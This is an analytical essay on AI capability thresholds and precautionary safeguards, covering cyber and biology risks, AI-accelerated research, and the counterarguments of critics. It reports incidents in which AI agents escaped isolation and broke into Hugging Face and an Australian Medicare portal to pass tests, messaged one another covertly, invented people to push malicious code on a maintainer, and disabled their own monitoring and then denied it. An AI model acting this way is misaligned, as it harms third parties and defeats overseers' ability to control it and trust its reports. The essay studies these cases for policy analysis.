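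Carlini and colleagues make the same comparison and expect it to hold "eventually". They think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" even if they don't. So Anthropic and its critics largely agree about the long-term outcome.

The comparison with fuzzers is weaker for the transition. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. More importantly, a fuzzer mostly just finds crashes. A skilled person then has to turn a crash into an attack, and the scarcity of such people probably did a lot to keep free fuzzers safe. The Firefox result suggests that this skill is becoming easy to obtain, and the history of fuzzers is poor evidence for what happens once it is.

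Kapoor and Narayanan also take the risks of the transition seriously. They recall a period in the internet's early years when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. They call Glasswing "important but insufficient" and accept that restricting access might help for a while. Their main doubt is how long it would help, given that open-weight models are only months behind.

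They have some support on that point. AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed their lag in cyber skills, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, though it didn't predict whether they would match Mythos's jump. Other closed models caught up faster. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the original Mythos Preview.

### What a head start is worth

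The value of a few months depends on what defenders do with them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

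There are innocent reasons for the low figure. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But that average can presumably include only flaws that already have a patch, and since 86% don't, it will tend to understate how long patching takes.

Organisations that fix their own code did far better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and companies using a weaker Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect roughly this pattern, in which well-staffed defenders gain a great deal and everyone else struggles to keep up.

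Suppose, for illustration, that widely used software contains 1,000 flaws that a Mythos-class model can find, and that attackers get such a model six months after defenders do. If maintainers patch 50 flaws a month, they fix 300 of them, or 30%, before attackers get the model. If they patch 150 a month, they fix 90%. Once patching is the bottleneck, finding flaws faster makes no difference, and the fraction of the danger that the safeguard removes (*r* in the earlier formula) depends more on maintainers than on Anthropic.

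Even a patch helps only the people who install it. Carlini and colleagues found that the model could also build exploits for known flaws that many users hadn't yet fixed, so after a patch is published, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Glasswing's figures cover only the defenders' side. Without a count of real attacks that used flaws found by a model, nobody can say whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

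Limiting access also works only if the limits hold. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that the US government forced Anthropic to take down the later Mythos 5, and a version with more safeguards called Fable 5, on 12 June. Anthropic said a narrow jailbreak had prompted this, and restored access on 30 June. Hersman, a former US defence official, calls the path from capability to misuse "clear" for cyberattacks, in contrast to biology, where real cases are rare. Hersman is right that cyberattackers exist, but that doesn't establish how much a model adds to what they can already do.

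### A $6.3 billion theft and a week of outages

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes the hijacking of an AI tool, which could place the theft among AI-enabled attacks, but it also describes months of preparation and sham job interviews.

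In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. The thieves may still have used AI for some of those steps. But marginal risk depends on what they could have done without AI, and on Segal's account they could have done most of the hack.

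A capability threshold wouldn't have helped Binance much, because it limits access to models that are good at attacking, and Binance's problem was an AI tool that attackers could take over. Giving that tool fewer permissions would have been a better defence than keeping Mythos away from the public.

The theft does show that well-organised attackers will spend months on a target and can get away with billions. It was still smaller than the $10 billion that Karnofsky uses as his lower bar for a catastrophe, and far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. (A theft also moves money to someone else, so the loss to society is smaller than the headline.)

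For supporters of thresholds, the more useful lesson may be how high the existing risk is. If thefts like this cost $6 billion a year and a new model made them 20% more common, the added cost would be $1.2 billion a year. A safeguard that prevented half of that increase would save $600 million, more than the $500 million cost of the safeguard in the earlier examples. This argument doesn't require anyone to believe in a catastrophe, but it would justify a rule about ordinary crime, and the companies have set their cyber thresholds much higher.

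There is even less reason to blame AI attackers for the outages of November 2026. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its failure.

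AI did play an indirect part. Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching, which makes at least one of the outages a harm caused by defence. Both Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that defenders gain more from AI and Anthropic's case for Glasswing should subtract such harms from the benefits to defenders.

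### Agents that broke into other people's systems

The evidence on loss of control changed more in 2026 than the evidence on cyberattack. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to stay isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, largely to look for ways to pass the test.

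According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", though its customers were unaffected.

OpenAI was slow to notice. Agents that were meant to work separately had been leaving one another messages since 12 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how extensive the messaging was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

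This incident is also some of the best evidence on the cyberattack threshold, because Hugging Face is a real company with real defences, which AISI's simulations lacked. In a technical report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI warned organisations not to assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. But the conditions were unusually favourable to the agents, which ran with reduced safeguards and used far more computing power than most criminals could afford.

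OpenAI then looked for other cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 that the company had published by 16 October, mostly from May and June and mostly discovered months later. In one, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning in writing that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed statistics from a government website that had initially blocked it.

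The published cases don't cover everyone affected. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required such disclosures, although OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki.

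The breach of an Australian Medicare portal has the best public record, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from one Australian agency, failed, and then broke into a statistics portal run by another. It retrieved some non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

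OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same, so the direct harm was small. The delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but told the Australian agency only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day.

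AISI has had the same problem as OpenAI. In July it ran a hacking test with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had the worst record. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

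By AISI's count, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The first figure can't be treated as a 21% rate of misbehaviour, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

AI agents at OpenAI have also weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

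None of these incidents came anywhere near a catastrophe, and they were rare. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But even a low rate can produce many incidents at that scale. If one run in ten million ends in a break-in, a billion runs will include about a hundred break-ins.

### Early evidence or faulty products

The incidents can be read as a "warning shot", to use OpenAI's own phrase, because they resemble small versions of what a loss-of-control threshold is about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that behaviour like this amounts to "severe misalignment" if it keeps happening, even if the agents rarely succeed.

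The deflationary reading, that a company built a faulty product and tested it carelessly, has considerable merit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods. Some of the tests may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the break-in. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

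Basic oversight was missing too. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the critique of evidence-based policy discussed earlier, told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the answer is to fix the rewards, give agents a way to abandon impossible tasks, and monitor them properly.

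That conclusion doesn't cover every case, since AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, also disputes that OpenAI's agent simply did as it was told, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the job.

Supporters of the deflationary reading may cite *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), written with Nobel Suhendra, but its argument is more philosophical than theirs. Archer and Suhendra think the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself because it imagines a system intelligent enough to overpower people but unable to see when carrying out an order literally has become absurd. They think a truly general intelligence would question the order. Because today's models can't, Archer and Suhendra conclude that the incidents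 mark "the boundaries of AI's generality".

This may be a good argument against the word "rogue", but it does little to weaken the case for a loss-of-control threshold. Anthropic's version depends on a system's access and capacity for subterfuge, and doesn't require the system to reflect on its purposes. Hugging Face had to clean up its servers whether or not the agents could truly question their instructions. Archer and Suhendra themselves say such systems still pose risks.

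*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a better way to tell the readings apart. It explains that an unreliable system improves as it becomes more capable, while one that has learned the wrong objective may get worse because it pursues that objective more effectively. So if these failures were ordinary faults, more capable models should have fewer of them.

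The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. But CNAS notes that some earlier releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable and better behaved than the models before them. The next few generations, trained with corrected rewards, should be a fairer test. If they still break into other people's systems, it will be much harder to attribute the break-ins to a few bad graders.

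For judging a threshold, the two readings conflict less than they seem to. A loss-of-control threat model starts with a product failure, in which a system does something its developers didn't want. The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor was about whether models pursue hidden aims and whether monitoring catches them. There is still little evidence of hidden aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) in July that the Hugging Face incident showed no sign of scheming or of misleading users. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they wrote down what they were doing.

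The record on monitoring is much worse for the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to shut down and redesign a system that misbehaved, and OpenAI did isolate the model and delay further training. But it could act only after noticing the misbehaviour, which took months in many of these cases even though the agents made little effort to hide.

### Which links the events support

The table sets each event against the five links of the threat model.

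| Event | What it supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos tests | The model adds help beyond older tools, and the technical steps succeed on undefended networks | Whether criminals would succeed against good defences |
| Project Glasswing | Defences can lag, because maintainers patch more slowly than models find flaws | Whether limiting access prevented any attacks |
| Binance theft | Skilled attackers try, and defences fail at a cost of billions | Whether a frontier model would have added anything |
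| November outages | None of the links directly, though rushed patching has costs | All five |
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents act against intentions and get into a real company, and monitoring misses them for weeks | Whether such an intrusion could become catastrophic or irreversible |
| Medicare breach | Agents act against intentions, and detection comes late | Whether an agent would do serious harm with more sensitive access |
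| AISI's July incident | Agents go beyond the intended scope of their task and try to deceive outsiders | Whether they would get past people who are less alert |

The fifth link, whether the safeguard would have prevented the harm, is the least certain for loss of control. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all activity in both. Those measures would probably have stopped the Medicare breach. The Hugging Face agents were already not supposed to have internet access, so the new block would have kept them offline only if it is stronger than the old one.

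## Judging safeguards imposed before the danger is shown

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on 7 August 2026 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold those controls were meant for. Anthropic had done much the same with a biological threshold in May 2025. Both decisions were clearly precautionary. Whether they were unreasonable depends on how much proof each company required, what it did next and what burdens that imposed.

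### Five decisions about particular models

| Model and date | Standard of proof | Safeguard | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic "could not rule out" that it needed the safeguards | Filters on biological weapons requests, stronger protection of the weights | "Moderate" extra computing, some legitimate requests blocked |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | OpenAI rated it "High" for biology without definitive evidence | Extra safeguards against biological misuse | None known |
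| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI "cannot rule out" the top cyber level | Isolation, monitoring, restricted access | Paused work, monitoring at about 20% of the computing it covers |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic treated it as over the threshold for known weapons | Protection against misuse and theft of the weights | None known |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic judged it not to be over the threshold for novel weapons | None required by that threshold | None from that threshold |

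The Opus 4 decision has the fullest public explanation. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but it knew that the model clearly beat its predecessor on some stand-in tasks and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic presented the safeguards as a proactive step, but its policy at the time required them for any model it hadn't shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

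The safeguards were fairly narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a limited range of material on biological weapons. The classifiers were aimed at long, detailed help with a weapons project, not at single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft in progress. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, and it judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was not near it.

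Anthropic understandably withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging anyone to act on them, but this means outsiders can't check the reasoning. The company also imposed the safeguards without a firm estimate of the number of potential attackers, which it listed among its uncertainties.

Two months later, OpenAI gave a "High" rating to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer to carry out tasks. MENA TECH describes "High" as the second most severe of OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

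By December 2025, OpenAI was planning for unfinished models "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The score of its best model on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, which gave the assumption at least some support.

The Astra decision concerned the level above, called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on a few days of tests and the views of experts, and published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) a day after reaching it. The company paused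 any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", although some of that cost came from the response to the Hugging Face break-in.

On 3 September, 27 days after the warning, OpenAI released Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model did meet the Critical threshold. The company had planned to limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first. OpenAI's own tests therefore supported the precaution in less than a month, and the company released the model despite its top rating. But the tests showed only what Astra could do, not how likely anyone was to cause a catastrophe with it.

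Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower biology threshold, for known weapons. In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. The Mythos 5.2 decision is evidence against the worry that a precautionary developer can never rule anything out.

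### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

Normally a person who wants to restrict something has to show that it's dangerous. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the developer has to show that its model falls short of the threshold, and the safeguards apply until the developer has shown this.

The choice between these rules matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they usually are near a threshold. Anthropic says that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to the threshold. Suppose the tests leave a 30% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. With that result, a rule that requires 95% confidence that the capability is present before restricting the model would leave it unrestricted, while a rule that requires 95% confidence that the capability is absent before leaving the model unrestricted would restrict it.

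The earlier formula shows when each rule makes sense. There, the chance that the capability would arrive cancelled out, because the developer paid only once it had arrived. Here the developer pays before it knows, so the chance that the capability is present, *x*, stays in the sum:

*x × r × p × L > C*

With the earlier figures, the safeguard is worth imposing only if *x* times *p* exceeds 1 in 1,000. The first reader, who puts *p* at 1 in 100, wants the safeguard whenever there's more than a 10% chance that the model has the capability. If that chance is 30%, she wants the safeguard, and the "cannot rule out" rule would impose it while the rule requiring proof would not. The second reader, who puts *p* at 1 in 100,000, doesn't want the safeguard even if *x* is 100%.

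"Cannot rule out" is therefore a sensible standard when the doubt is about what a model can do. It does not address the objection of most of the critics, who doubt that a catastrophe would follow.

A good practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the test results and the money for better tests. Having to pay for safeguards until it shows they're unnecessary gives it a reason to run harder tests. It would have a reason to avoid those tests if nobody could restrict its model without proof of danger.

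The drawback is that a temporary safeguard can become permanent by default. Once a model does well on every exam-style test, only a long and expensive trial could show that it is below the threshold. In April 2026, eleven months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, had crossed the threshold for helping novices. A critic could fairly ask for a date by which the developer must either produce better evidence or explain why it can't.

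### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

All of those decisions concerned existing models, but on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold because of models it hadn't yet built.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The first is a model that could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff for a comparable price. The second is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast, so that a single year brings progress that would normally have taken two.

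The doubling must hold against both the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest extended progress it has seen under those conditions. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the change. It must also seem likely that the trend would bring even greater acceleration if it continued. Anthropic meets the threshold if it will "observe or expect" all this.

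Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic.) Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast to double total growth. They must improve 2.5 times as fast if computing power accounts for a third of normal growth, and three times as fast if it accounts for half.

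Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI doesn't supply. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so the effective amount of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Speeding up methods two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra rounds this up to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a company at this threshold already relies heavily on AI to do its research.

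Anthropic came to its declaration slowly. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February case for low risk from automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The unredacted version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted central estimate was just under double, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also called a speed-up of more than double "plausible".

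METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed this "early warning threshold" by 15 July, but that the catastrophic risk they posed was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't yet crossed it.

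On 26 October Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November its system card for Mythos 5.2 stated, with some uncertainty, that the model didn't meet the threshold. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its general pace, not on what current models had shown. The last two statements are compatible because the system card was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the research is heading.

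This looks like pure precaution, since the company acted on a forecast. But the indicators lag. Zinner explains that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is over. If the pace has doubled, six months spent confirming the trend allows as much progress as a year did before. The company's record also suggests that it tends to declare acceleration too late rather than too early.

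The forecast is hard to assess because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. A prospectus is also an odd place to make the announcement. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose every risk and a commercial reason to sound as if its technology is advancing quickly, and both give it reason to say that the threshold has been met.

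Critics of precaution have little to object to in what follows from the declaration. Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work and having AI search the records for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also calls for security research, systematic tests of alignment and reports open to outside review. These plans don't include a pause. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. It is still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, so people who take the danger seriously have more reason to complain than critics of precaution do.

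### METR's acceleration and CRUX's rejected papers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public evidence on whether the threshold had also been met by observation. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

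Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes two, so the index can't show whether Anthropic is just above or just below the threshold of two. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

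METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In that case, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, compared with the full increase to 1.9. That is short of a doubling, but Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation explain a substantial part of a doubling. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable conclusion from the central estimate, though a bold one given the interval around it.

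The CRUX tests seem to support the opposite conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues use CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, open-ended work, to look for early signs that AI can automate AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that frontier agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on tasks where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like.

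The two findings are compatible because METR and CRUX measured different things. CRUX tested whether agents can do research by themselves, which bears on the first way of meeting Anthropic's threshold, a model that replaces the whole research staff. Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to that. METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together. An assistant that can't write a publishable paper can still speed up a research team by helping it write code, run experiments and find bugs in a fraction of the time.

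CRUX is more useful for challenging what people infer from METR's number. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it may rise quickly while open-ended ability lags. If choosing good research questions becomes the limiting step, the acceleration could level off. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This directly answers the critics, who think progress depends almost entirely on bottlenecks. Unfortunately, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so the critics can't examine the part of the study that matters most to them.

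New results could weaken either side's case. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with each generation, and if agents start producing papers that reviewers accept, the argument from open-ended work will be less convincing. If Anthropic's pace falls back while AI does more of the work, the forecast behind its declaration was wrong.

### A break-even chance and the numbers behind it

Rearranging the earlier formula gives the break-even chance of catastrophe, which is the cost divided by the loss the safeguard could prevent:

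*p = C ÷ (r × L)*

A $500 million safeguard that halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss breaks even when *p*, the chance of the loss without the safeguard, is $500 million divided by $500 billion, or 1 in 1,000. The method is attractive because nobody has to know *p* exactly. They only have to decide whether it's above or below 1 in 1,000, which is much easier if they think it's far from that, such as 1 in 20 or 1 in a million.

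Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a probability for AI catastrophe. This objection applies to *p*, and it is strongest for loss of control. But the other three numbers are also uncertain, and the break-even chance is very sensitive to them.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| The safeguard costs $50 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| The safeguard costs $5 billion | 1 in 100 |
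| The safeguard removes 5% of the danger instead of half | 1 in 100 |
| The loss is $100 billion | 1 in 100 |
| The last three changes together | Certainty |

In the last row, the catastrophe would have to be certain without the safeguard for the safeguard just to break even. Each of the three changes is well within the range over which informed people disagree.

A safeguard's cost is hard to measure, even with figures from a company's accounts. If a company says only that monitoring takes 20% as much computing as the work it covers, readers can't calculate the total without knowing how much work that is. It's even harder to put a monetary value on a biologist's blocked question or a two-week delay to a model that might have been useful to millions of people.

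Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the drawbacks of restriction grow over time. In their essay on extraordinary intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe how limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though governments could control enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals catch up within months. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect a government that starts by restricting a few models to need ever more intrusive powers, perhaps including licences for open-weight models. If they are right, anyone judging the first restriction should also count some of the drawbacks of the later ones.

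This argument makes a good case against a worldwide effort to keep a capability scarce, but a weak one against a filter on one company's model. Anthropic can switch off a classifier next month, and using one doesn't commit anyone to licensing. The essay is about government intervention in general and doesn't single out capability thresholds.

If the risk is too uncertain to calculate, nobody can show that releasing a model without safeguards is worthwhile either. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that do well whatever the risk turns out to be. An expensive, permanent safeguard fails that test, but a cheap, reversible one comes close to meeting it, because it is worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe is low, and a developer can remove it if it proves to be a mistake.

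### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They use three criteria to judge how extraordinary an intervention is. The first is whether it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people before any harm has occurred. The second is whether it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, as when a government restricts a toolmaker because criminals might use the tool. The third is whether it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. An extraordinary intervention doesn't have to meet all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

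The table applies these marks to four kinds of measure. Its judgements extend their argument to cases they mostly don't discuss.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens those not directly responsible? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own limits on biological misuse | Yes | Partly, because some legitimate users lose access | No, because the state isn't involved |
| A company's own controls on its agents | Less so since the 2026 break-ins | No, because the company runs the agents | No, because the state isn't involved |
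| A threshold in a law such as SB 1047 | Mostly | Yes for misuse, no for loss of control | No, because elected legislators vote on it |
| An emergency order to withdraw a model | Usually | Yes for misuse, no for loss of control | Yes |

Voluntary thresholds look fairly ordinary. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's mild view of voluntary testing, which they say could give defenders more time to prepare.

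Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about burdening the wrong people fits misuse much better than loss of control, the threshold they consider most speculative. A terrorist who uses a chatbot is responsible for the harm, but if a company's own agent breaks into a government website, there is no other wrongdoer to pursue, so a rule that restricts the company restricts the party that caused the harm.

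A precautionary law can still go through the democratic process. Legislators debated SB 1047 in public and passed it, and an elected governor vetoed it. If officials relied on executive power alone, the US government's forced withdrawal of Mythos 5 in June 2026 looks more like the kind of action that worries Kapoor and Narayanan.

They support their warning with two episodes from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who had knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking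 and shopping.

Encryption is a good example of how much harm a precautionary rule can do when it stops a useful technology from spreading. It's less clear how far the example applies to AI thresholds, because an encryption program can't plan an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a contrary case, in which terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance that the public accepted.

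Critics challenge supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop. Capability thresholds do better on this than most proposals because they specify in writing which ability triggers which restriction. But the people who write the thresholds keep changing them, which removes this advantage.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer investment in resilience as the less restrictive alternative. Yet they call the US government's record on it underwhelming, and say that it needs many agencies to cooperate, while an order to a few companies needs only the executive branch. They also predict that governments that don't invest in resilience will be forced into extraordinary action. A supporter of thresholds can reply that an alternative nobody has funded isn't available yet. This supports a temporary safeguard, as long as someone uses the time to build the alternative.

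### How much proof a government should need

In their 2024 essay on existential risk probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political principle that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts open-weight models asks the people who benefit from them to give something up, so it owes them an explanation they could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's guess about human extinction meets that standard.

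This argument is separate from the cost-benefit sum, since it would apply even if the forecaster were right. It is also an argument about the state, and Anthropic doesn't need every reasonable person to agree before it puts a filter on its own product.

The principle has force against a legal threshold, but applied strictly it would also count against allowing a powerful model's release. Reasonable people also reject the belief that release is safe, and they bear the risk if a company goes ahead anyway. The principle works better as a requirement that governments give reasons a doubter can check, such as a trial in which half the novices succeeded with the model and few did without it, rather than a statement that experts put the chance at 3%.

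Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in their critique of evidence-based AI policy that too high a standard of proof can suppress the evidence needed to meet it. Companies control access to their models and decide what to publish, so they control much of the evidence. A government that waits for strong evidence will also neglect harms that are diffuse or have no precedent, because these are harder to count. They compare the situation to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. They conclude that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and that it makes no sense to postpone such rules for lack of evidence.

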